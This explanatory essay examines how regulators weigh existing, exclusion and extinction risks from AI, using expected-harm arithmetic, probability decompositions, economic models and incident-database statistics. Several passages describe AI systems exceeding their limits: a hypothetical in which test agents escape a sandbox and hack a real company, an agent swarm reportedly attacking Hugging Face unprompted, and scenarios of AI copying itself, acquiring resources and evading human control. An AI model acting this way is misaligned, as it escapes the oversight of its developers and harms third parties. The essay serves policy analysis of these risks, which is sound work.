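# How regulators choose which AI risks to address first

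## Why AI risks compete, and three groups they fall into

Prioritising AI risks means deciding which of the harms that AI causes, or may come to cause, get staff, money, rules and attention first. Any government that regulates AI does this, whether or not it publishes a list. The risks have little in common. One is that a lender's scoring software rejects people because of the district they live in. Another is that schools and hospitals come to rely on models and computers owned by a handful of foreign firms. A third is that a future system escapes human control and kills very large numbers of people, or everyone.

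These examples represent the three main groups of risk in the debate. Existing risks are harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and unsafe automated decisions. Exclusion risks are risks that a few firms or states will control AI, leaving other people or countries with no share in its benefits and no say in decisions about it. Extinction risks are risks that AI leads to the death of all humans. Much of the writing on extinction also covers the risk of lesser disasters, usually called catastrophic risk, though authors differ on how severe a disaster must be to count as catastrophic.

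The dispute over which AI risks to address first became prominent in 2023. In May, heads of AI companies and many researchers signed a short statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In November, the British government hosted other governments at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety, and some critics complained that the summit gave too little attention to harms AI was already causing.

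### What runs short

A parliament has time for only so many bills, so a bill on one AI problem can leave no time for a bill on another. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain might begin with a narrow bill on AI safety, but recommends that the government deliver a roadmap for the rest of AI law alongside it. The think tank also says existing regulators need much more funding, expertise and legal power for the duties they already have.

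Specialist staff are scarcer still. Governments often make consequential decisions about AI while understaffed and short of key expertise, according to the *Annual Report 2024* of GovAI, a research organisation that trains people for such posts. An engineer examining a new model for dangerous abilities cannot at the same time audit the software that flags welfare claimants for fraud. Enforcement also costs money, since a regulator that takes a large firm to court needs investigators, technical witnesses and lawyers for years. These constraints are more severe for poorer administrations. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes Latin America as having tight resources, fragmented institutions and a dependence on foreign technology firms, and as unlikely to agree quickly on common rules.

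AI risks also compete for attention. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024 report* (2024) summarises a January 2024 talk by Jovan Kurbalija, the founder and director of DiploFoundation, which works on digital policy and diplomacy. According to the summary, AI as a whole was filling the "limited bandwidth" of policy, diplomatic and academic circles, while developing countries needed work on infrastructure, data protection, cybersecurity and online trade. If he is right, AI risks are competing for attention that AI has already taken from other subjects.

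The competition between risks is only partial. A team that can inspect a model's training data can help with both discrimination and safety cases, and the Tony Blair Institute suggests that regulators may need to share some capacity of this kind. But a shared team's time is also limited, so cases still compete for it.

A regulator that ranks nothing and deals with whatever comes in still addresses some risks before others. Complaints come from people who know that a machine harmed them, so a loan applicant who never learns about the scoring software files none. Newspapers favour dramatic stories, statutory deadlines reflect what an earlier parliament worried about, and large firms can afford to ask for meetings. A risk with no victim yet, no complainant and no deadline is dealt with last. That may be the right order, but when a regulator chooses not to rank risks, the order is hard for outsiders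 to contest because nobody has given a reason for it.

### The basic terms

A hazard is anything able to cause harm: a biased scoring model, or a system that can help someone break into a power grid. It becomes a risk when people are exposed to it. Probability is how likely the harm is within a stated period, and a figure without a period means very little. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it came, whether one counts deaths, money or lost rights. Expected harm combines the two:

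expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose one hazard is certain to kill 5,000 people this year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The formula gives expected harms of 5,000 and 8,000 deaths, so the second hazard ranks first. If its probability is instead one in ten million, its expected harm drops to 800 deaths and the first hazard ranks higher. Few people could credibly claim to know which of those two probabilities is right.

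Tractability, meaning how much a given effort would reduce a risk, can reverse the order again. Under the first estimate, the remote disaster causes 8,000 expected deaths and the ordinary hazard causes 5,000. If a team of ten could halve the ordinary hazard but reduce the remote one by only one per cent, it would prevent 2,500 expected deaths by working on the ordinary hazard and 80 by working on the remote one. Two regulators can therefore agree on every fact and still address different risks first, if one ranks risks by size and the other by how much good ten more staff would do.

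Uncertainty is a separate matter from probability. A fair coin has a probability of one half and almost no uncertainty about that figure, whereas someone who answers "fifty-fifty" about an event without precedent may mean only that they have no idea. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio offers a way of laying such a judgement open. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks the probability of catastrophe into parts: a precondition A; two routes to disaster, B and C, either of which is enough once A holds; and D, the proposition that existing defences would protect us anyway. The reader supplies a probability for each, and the risk, if society carries on as it is, comes to roughly

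P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

Setting all four probabilities to one half gives 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. Raising only the confidence in the defences, from one half to nine tenths, cuts the result fivefold, to below 4%. The middle term also treats B and C as independent. If the two routes tend to open together, the chance of at least one opening is lower than the formula gives. Bengio invites readers to enter a whole distribution instead of a single value, which is more honest for someone who does not know the value. People must still choose the inputs themselves, but two people can use the formula to find out which of the four they disagree about.

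### Kurbalija's three horizons

*How can we deal with AI risks?*, which Kurbalija wrote the week after the Bletchley summit, sorts AI risks by how soon they will arrive and how well we understand them. The short-term risks are "known knowns": lost jobs, threats to personal data and intellectual property, loss of human agency, mass-produced fake text, video and sound, misuse in education, and new dangers to cybersecurity. Kurbalija thought existing regulation could often deal with these, though it would take more concerted effort.

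The medium-term "known unknowns" are risks we can foresee without knowing how bad they will get. His example is a world in which a few big companies control all the AI knowledge, much as they now control people's data, and so dominate business and politics. He put this five to ten years away and named competition law, data protection and intellectual property as the tools against it. The long-term "unknown unknowns" are the extinction risks, in which AI comes to control people instead of serving them. For these he could offer only scenario building and precaution, methods for thinking under ignorance that he borrowed from climate policy.

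Kurbalija wanted governments to address all three, and he faulted the summit's joint text, the Bletchley Declaration, for mentioning short-term risks only in passing and the middle ones not at all. But *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from the British campaign group Connected by Data, describes the declaration as beginning with many of AI's existing uses and harms. Both accounts may be fair, since a diplomatic text can open with one subject and emphasize another.

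His three horizons only partly match the three groups. The short term corresponds to existing risks and the long term to extinction risks, which he names outright. The middle term covers only half of exclusion. It includes the concentration of control in a few companies, but not the people and countries left out, and he does not use the word "exclusion" in the text. The summary of his January 2024 talk is a closer match. It lists "extinction", "immediate" and "exclusivity" risks, the last meaning that AI development marginalises or excludes certain communities. But software wrote the summary, and Digital Watch does not guarantee its accuracy, so it is weak evidence that he used these three labels himself.

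An essay published by APC, an international network of groups concerned with the internet and social justice, similarly separates short-term effects from an existential crisis. Its author would focus most on the period between them.

### Four ways in which the groups differ

Each horizon label covers when a harm comes, how certain it is, how large it is and who bears it. This makes the labels easy to remember, but it is also their weakness, because these are separate questions and a risk that comes early need not be small or certain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each large-scale risk by a set of separate dimensions, then maps the causal steps that lead to the harm so that a safeguard can be added at a particular step.

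Time is the least reliable guide. In 2023 Kurbalija expected corporate control of AI knowledge in five to ten years. By January 2026, in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), he was describing the capture of people's knowledge by AI companies as something "happening currently". A risk he had placed in the middle term had begun in a little over two years. Some people were facing middle-term risks even before his forecast. Executive Education Blog's *The variable geometry of AI governance*, from around the time of that forecast, says that countries and populations are already suffering from digital divides and digital poverty.

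Regulators weighing long-term risks need to know both when a harm might occur and when preparation has to start, because the two dates can be far apart. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued, in reply to the May statement, that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the pandemic, the war in Ukraine or climate change. Brauner and Chan, writing in TIME the same year, reached the opposite conclusion by looking at when preparation has to start rather than when the harm would occur. They argued that a horizon of about twenty years leaves little time to build complex global institutions.

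Ranked by certainty, the groups do fall roughly into Kurbalija's order, because courts and auditors can examine existing harms but not an extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* goes further, arguing that unknowns multiply so fast over time that planning around distant forecasts is impractical. Even so, extinction is a known unknown with very wide error bars. It isn't an "unknown unknown", a danger nobody has thought of, because people have thought about it enough to break it into four conditional probabilities. The distinction matters because a regulator can commission research on a question it can state.

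Measuring the size of a risk requires a unit of harm and a count of how often that harm occurs. One wrongful refusal of credit is minor compared with a war, but millions of them may not be. Extinction has the largest possible death toll by definition. Exclusion is the hardest to measure because much of what people lose is a say in decisions, and there is no agreed measure of that.

The risks also differ in who bears the harm. Extinction would affect everyone, including the officials who set priorities, while existing harms fall unevenly, often on people with little power to object. In the expert survey summarized in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, respondents judged AI users and affected stakeholders the most vulnerable across the risks, and gave the main responsibility to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. Inkstick's *Pitting Existential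 Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks Is a False Dichotomy* observes that international meetings on AI have mainly involved countries with the means to develop it. The countries most likely to be shut out of AI have therefore had the least part in deciding what counts as a risk. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, ask people to separate the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk. Timing, certainty and size are mostly matters for evaluation, but how much weight to give different people's losses is a political question that better data will not settle.

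### Two cases that cross the lines

Kurbalija classes job loss as a known known, and part of it can be measured. A statistics office can count workers by trade and age group, and compare trades that use AI heavily with those that do not. A fall in employment in the trades that use AI heavily is an existing harm, though an economist still has to separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy.

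If the job losses fall on young workers first, then last and spread, the harm gradually becomes exclusion. People who never get a first job in programming or law do not acquire the skills for a second, and money that employers once paid in wages goes to the owners of the AI systems. Countries that have such owners can tax them, but other countries lose the jobs without gaining that revenue. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave only five of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 even with pragmatic countermeasures, and "inequality & unemployment" was one of them. In the survey, "catastrophic" can mean a million deaths or a financial loss above 100 billion dollars. A million workers would reach the financial threshold, without any deaths, if each lost a little over 100,000 dollars in earnings.

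How officials classify job loss affects what the government does about it. Job loss calls for retraining and income support if they classify it as an existing harm, but raises questions of competition law, taxation and who owns the AI systems if they classify it as exclusion. A government can start retraining once losses show up in the statistics, but new rules on ownership and tax take years to prepare.

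In the other case, which is hypothetical, a developer is testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escape the test's isolated environment and break into the systems of a real company unconnected to the test.

By the four questions, this would be an existing harm because it would already have happened, beyond doubt, on a limited scale and to an identifiable company. A prosecutor or a cybersecurity agency would know how to handle it. But anyone concerned with loss of control, the usual route by which AI is supposed to lead to extinction, would care less about the damage to the company than about the agents having acted outside the limits their developer set.

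Such a break-in would be much weaker evidence about extinction. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, and they can break into a company's systems without aiming to hurt people. In Bengio's terms, the break-in would mostly be evidence about D, the strength of existing defences, and that evidence could be mixed. The isolation failed, but if the company noticed the intruders quickly and the developer stopped them, other defences held. A regulator who scored the break-in only by the damage done would rank it below many frauds and miss the reason for investigating it.

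## The case for putting extinction and catastrophe first

The case for putting extinction first has four premises: extinction would be a total and irreversible loss, its probability is not negligible, the time to prepare is short, and companies and ordinary regulators, left to themselves, will spend too little on prevention. The case needs all four, because a regulator has no reason to put other work aside for a disaster that is centuries away or that companies already spend enough to prevent. A regulator who investigates a small break-in for what it may reveal about later systems is already acting on part of this case.

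The best-known public text in this tradition contains almost none of that argument, which comes from longer texts. The statement of May 2023, printed in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), is a single sentence calling for the world to treat extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement does not compare extinction with fraud or discrimination by AI, and the press release adds that it is crucial to address the harms people already feel. Someone could therefore sign the statement and still want an AI regulator to begin with existing risks.

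### A loss that nobody could repair

Regulators mostly learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the faulty part, the airline replaces it on other planes, and the families receive compensation. Extinction would leave nobody to investigate or receive compensation, so governments can act only before it happens.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, apply the same reasoning to disasters that some people survive. They fear that humans may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, which pursue goals and act in the world without step-by-step direction. Developers train a system with a reward signal that only approximates what they want, so the system may learn to pursue the literal goal instead of the intended one. Training also cannot cover every situation the system will meet later. A system with an unintended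 goal and enough skill at hacking and persuasion could acquire money and allies, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, and exploit flaws in the software that banks, supply chains and armies depend on.

People might also hand control to AI systems. If these systems become cheaper and faster than human workers, a company or army that insists on human checks may lose to a rival that drops them. Bengio and Hinton's group think AI systems could gradually come to hold critical roles in society this way, without anyone having decided that they should. All of this concerns systems that did not exist when the group wrote, and they concede that researchers have no consensus on the exact ways extreme risks arise.

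Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are much more confident. Their research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, treats loss of control, probably ending in extinction, as the default outcome if companies soon build AI that far surpasses humans in every strategically relevant activity. Their reason is that developers barely understand how their systems work and have no robust way to steer them. The agenda also covers misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule, so much of what it recommends applies to catastrophic risk more broadly.

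### How low a probability is low enough to ignore

In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A month earlier the company had rated the risk of its own models going off the rails as "low", up from "very low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Both are judgements rather than measurements, and they may be compatible, since a company can trust its present models while its staff fear later ones.

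The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that a government does not need a high probability of disaster to take the risk seriously. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he writes that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had called talk of AI doomsday a distraction from present risks.

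Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home someone who is would be far worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people go free, because convicting the innocent is worse. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction could end humanity, so Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it. As a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species, he uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he estimates at about one in 10 million flights. The limit is crude partly because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, whereas extinction happens only once. Even so, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction implies 800 expected deaths, which is enough to justify paying somebody to look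 into it.

Price makes a good case for assessing extinction risk but a weaker one for putting it first, since many other dangers would also meet such a low standard, and he wants regulators to work on short-term and long-term risks together. The asymmetry he relies on also shrinks as the potential losses from the response grow. If the alarm is false, a research programme wastes some salaries, but stopping AI development for decades could lead to deaths if AI would have produced new medicines in that time. Regulators should therefore require stronger evidence for responses that risk greater losses.

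### A ranking that turns on one number

If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll is eight million. A programme that cuts that chance by a tenth, to 0.09%, would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. That is 80 times as many as a programme certain to save 10,000 people from harms that AI already causes.

If the true chance is 100 times smaller, at 0.001%, the same programme averts 8,000 expected deaths, and the regulator should choose the option certain to avert 10,000. The ranking changes at a chance of one in 80,000, and no observation available to a regulator can show whether the true chance is above or below that. If humanity survives the next hundred years, that will fit a 0.1% chance almost exactly as well as a 0.001% chance.

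The assumption that the programme would cut the chance by a tenth is also a guess. At the original 0.1%, a programme that cut the chance by only a thousandth of its value would avert 8,000 expected deaths and again come second. Those who would put extinction first therefore need a credible account of what their programme does, as well as a credible probability.

Ranking risks by expected harm has a well-known problem with tiny probabilities, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to kill some enormous number of people unless you hand over your wallet. You hardly believe him, but he can always name a number large enough that the expected harm outweighs the loss of your wallet. If governments reasoned like this, whoever described the biggest disaster would set their priorities. Price agrees that the worry is reasonable but says it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities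 people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. He would leave it to experts to separate serious warnings from idle ones. That answer is enough for someone who accepts a figure like 10%, but it gives someone who thinks the figure is one in a million little reason to rank AI disaster above a certain harm.

Counting only people now alive limits the problem, because the harm cannot exceed eight billion deaths and a one-in-10-billion chance of it amounts to less than one expected death. Including future generations removes that limit. With a trillion future people included, the lower estimate of 0.001% gives ten million expected losses. The programme averts a million of them, which again outweighs the certain 10,000. A government that ranks risks by expected harm should therefore say whose lives it is counting, because that choice can matter as much as the probability.

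Others object to the estimates themselves. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts may be reasonable over one year or even five, but that the accuracy of longer forecasts is so hard to judge that they are almost useless for policy. It adds that estimates should start from zero because the base rate of human extinction is zero. This second argument is weak because any species that checks its record will find that it has not yet died out, however close it came, and because the human record contains no AI systems of the kind in question.

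The doubt about accuracy is harder to answer. Price replies that officials routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and that doing nothing is also a choice. He is right that a regulator cannot avoid the problem by declining to estimate. But his reply gives no reason to prefer 0.1% to 0.001%, and the conclusion of the example depends entirely on which figure is used.

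Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when AI systems reach specified capabilities, so that requirements tighten if progress is fast and relax if it is slow. Legislators could agree on these triggers even if they disagree about when AI systems will reach them. But the triggers depend on tests, which Bengio and colleagues warn can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. They therefore recommend large safety margins. Deciding how large the margins should be is again partly a judgement about probability.

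### How much time is left

In 2024, Bengio and his colleagues argued that governments must take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans across many critical domains in the 2020s or 2030s. They noted that the world had taken decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that taking decades to respond to AI could be too slow. In 2025, Barnett and Scher wrote that systems smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the same period.

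In January 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI laboratory, wrote in an essay that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He was also critical of what he called "doomerism", which he thought had often sounded like religion or science fiction. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making AI systems' goals match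 what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

The Indian Express reported that Altman agreed the industry should pace itself and that Hassabis called the direction correct. These men run companies that sell AI, and they may gain from rules that bind their rivals or from looking responsible. But slowing down would also cost them money, so we can't judge whether they are right from their self-interest alone. Amodei's forecast has an advantage over most estimates of extinction because it falls within a period in which even sceptics think forecasting can work, and in a year people will know more about whether it was sound. However, it concerns a very expensive disaster. Extinction would require further steps, for which he gives no comparable date.

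In October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents with AI systems capable of hacking. As a first step, they wanted developers to keep the most advanced models physically disconnected from outside networks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and that he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. Engineering failures are also a good reason to require better containment, so the disagreement matters less for that first step than for what comes afterwards. If LeCun is right, an ordinary cybersecurity agency could do most of the work.

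### Who pays for prevention

An AI company has less reason than society does to spend on preventing a global disaster. It collects the revenue from releasing a more capable model, but most of the people who would die in a disaster are not its customers, and no court can make it pay more than it owns. Competition makes this worse, since a careful company risks losing business to a careless one. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and ask large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. That third would pay for work on bias as well as on extinction risks.

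Ordinary regulators who wait for complaints or accidents will also do too little about extinction. But Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters in October 2026 that the EU's AI Act was sufficient for the risks from rogue AI systems. Even if she is wrong, companies underinvest in preventing other harms too. When a lender's software wrongly rejects applicants, for example, other people bear the harm. This underinvestment shows that governments should pay for more prevention than companies would choose, but not which kind should come first.

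*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), begins with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during a pandemic with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that sum could justify spending about 5% of GDP annually, if the money removed the whole risk.

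His model drops that last assumption. An average person divides income between consumption and prevention, and a single moment of danger comes at the end of a period, normally ten years. With spending x, the chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything on prevention, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. The person keeps spending on prevention until another dollar of it is worth no more than another dollar of consumption.

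The baseline answer is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Chance of extinction 2% | 23.2% |
| Chance of extinction 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chance of extinction 0.1% | 0% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
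| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He also ran ten million simulations, drawing the chance of extinction evenly from between 0% and 2% and varying the other uncertain inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. At the 0.1% risk used in the worked example, optimal spending in the model is zero because each reduction in risk is expensive, whereas the worked example leaves out the cost of the programme.

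The large figures in the March 2025 working paper need some caution. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, but by Jones's valuation, removing all of the removable risk is worth only about 0.6 of a year's GDP. The model seems to include the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year of lost consumption. The same thing happens in his test for whether to spend anything. He multiplies the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5) by the number of years (10) and the value of removal (0.6), which gives 3, and any result above 1 justifies spending. Counting the cost of all ten years removes the 10 and leaves 0.3, so the best baseline spending would be zero. On that reading, spending on prevention is justified only once the chance of extinction reaches somewhere between 2% and 4%. A large budget could still be defended at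 the medians of 5% or 10% in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, but not at his baseline of 1%.

Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was. His model is better suited to a finance ministry than to an AI regulator because it compares preventing extinction with private consumption, not with preventing fraud or discrimination. A regulator with a fixed budget would need to know which kind of prevention does more good for the same money.

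### Whether regulators would know what to do

A government could accept all four premises and still not know which rule would make extinction less likely. Amodei concedes much of this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and that laws written in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of missing the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore first supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents.

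He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a release only on those grounds, so a model that passed the four tests could still go on sale even if it was seriously discriminatory. He would address lost jobs in other ways, such as wage insurance and taxation.

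In his September essay, Amodei says that pausing in 2023 to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a regulator who had put extinction first that year could have done little except gather information. Bengio and colleagues hold that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early. The two positions are partly compatible, because some preparation is useful whatever form the danger takes. Technical staff, incident reports and whistleblower protections would have helped, while a detailed test for a 2023 model might have been obsolete within a year or two.

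Bengio and his co-authors also want developers, rather than regulators, to be responsible for showing that risks are acceptable. A developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its plans keep risks within limits the government sets. Aviation and medical-device companies already do this. The regulator would then check the argument for flaws, which is easier than writing one but still requires experts whom many governments lack.

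Barnett and Scher draw a more drastic conclusion from the same ignorance. Because nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe, they want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, partly by controlling specialised chips. They favour later using it for a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They consider today's light regulation extremely unsafe. They also see unacceptable risks in a US government race to build advanced AI, or in rival states restraining one another by threatening sabotage. Stopping a project takes less scientific understanding than making it safe, but far more cooperation between states. Barnett and Scher list difficulty, delayed benefits and the lack of a complete strategy among their plan's drawbacks.

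Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise behind a halt. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this doesn't require drastic intervention. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, summarises their policy advice as reducing uncertainty, building society's resilience to shocks, and avoiding drastic measures that would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, their view that people can control AI without aligning its goals.

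Resilience is a good answer to a disaster that leaves most institutions standing, such as a botnet that shuts down banks for a week. It cannot help after an extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to rely on resilience depends on their being right that people will stay in control of AI. Incident reports and outside tests would help to show whether people are staying in control, and a regulator can justify these measures at a much lower probability of extinction than it would need to justify a worldwide halt to AI development.

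## The case for putting existing harms first

One reason to put existing harms first is that investigators can examine them, which they cannot do for an extinction that has not happened. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam. They allege that the group used voice-cloning technology to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million), according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms from AI. Investigators in such a case can find out who lost money, how much and to whom.

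People who take this view also argue that governments should not trade the rights people have now against speculative future losses. They point out that laws against many existing harms are already in force, and that regulators learn by enforcing them. They also argue that AI companies gain when public debate turns to hypothetical systems. These arguments do not depend on one another, so a regulator who trusts the companies' motives can still accept the first two.

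### Harms with known victims

The Taipei figures are allegations, and a court may find smaller ones. They imply an average loss of about US$1,400 per victim. AI did not cause all of that loss, because swindlers ran romance scams long before voice cloning existed. To measure what AI added, a regulator would have to estimate how many victims would have kept their money without it.

In other cases the public knows the victim's name. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists Robert Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman whom Florida police reportedly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Someone in Dillon's position can describe what happened, sue the police and tell a court what remedy would be adequate.

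Even this argument depends on a forecast that frauds like last year's will continue, because a regulator can only prevent future ones. That forecast is safer than one about extinction because it extends a recent pattern by only a year or two, and the regulator soon learns whether it was right.

The regulator can also check whether its work helped. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings, and that AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. By contrast, a claim that a programme would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth is a guess.

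### What an incident count leaves out

Databases of AI incidents are growing quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects cases from the news. Its monthly total peaked at 435 in January 2026. By mid-November it listed about 19,000 entries, but these include hazards, meaning events that could plausibly cause harm but have not yet. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates across three databases, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

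Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of reported AI incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often that use does harm. A rising count therefore does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. If use doubles while harm per use falls by a quarter, incidents rise by half even though each use has become safer.

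Reporting habits also change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists lose interest in incidents that have become routine. It suggests that under-reporting is much the larger effect. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on what researchers choose to look into. The AI Incident Database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, many of them from Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there, then worked backwards through local coverage and found incidents that foreign media had largely ignored. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A country may have few entries because nobody has searched its local coverage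 in this way.

Incidents also vary greatly in size, but each counts as one in the AI Incident Database. Incident 1824, the Taipei scam, has more than 20,000 alleged victims. In Incident 1825, a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, and nobody was injured.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to correct for this when they studied chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in users who ask for support. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When they estimated how many cases each entry stood for, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individuals and three concerned safety tests, so almost all of that year's total must come from the other three, which each summarised many cases. One of those three drew on a statement by OpenAI about numbers of users. Much of the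 apparent increase may therefore exist only because a company published a figure in 2025.

Companies seldom volunteer such information. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the organisations providing or deploying the AI had reported fewer than 2% of incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches posts on X for evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, notes that confidentiality rules may prevent professional developers from sharing what they see. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, all reported by third parties, such as journalists or litigants, rather than by the children. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report.

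Reporting laws do little to fill these gaps. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither state law covers a loan applicant wrongly rejected by a lender's software.

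All this weakens the claim that existing harms are well documented. A regulator that ranked harms by recorded incidents would tend to protect people whom English-speaking journalists already write about, but many supporters of this case are most concerned about people with little power to complain. The best reply is that regulators can go looking for harm, as Atherton did in Kosovo, instead of waiting for complaints. They can inspect company records and test the software that lenders and welfare offices use. But they would then be spending money before anyone has documented the harm. The remaining difference between existing harms and extinction is that investigators can find existing harms if they look.

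Investigators who have found the harms still have to compare them. In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the severity of harm in the same ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where zero is the level expected by chance and one is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few to settle how reliable such ratings are, but the score suggests that reviewers would disagree on how to rank harms even if they had a complete record.

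### AlgorithmWatch's charge of false precision

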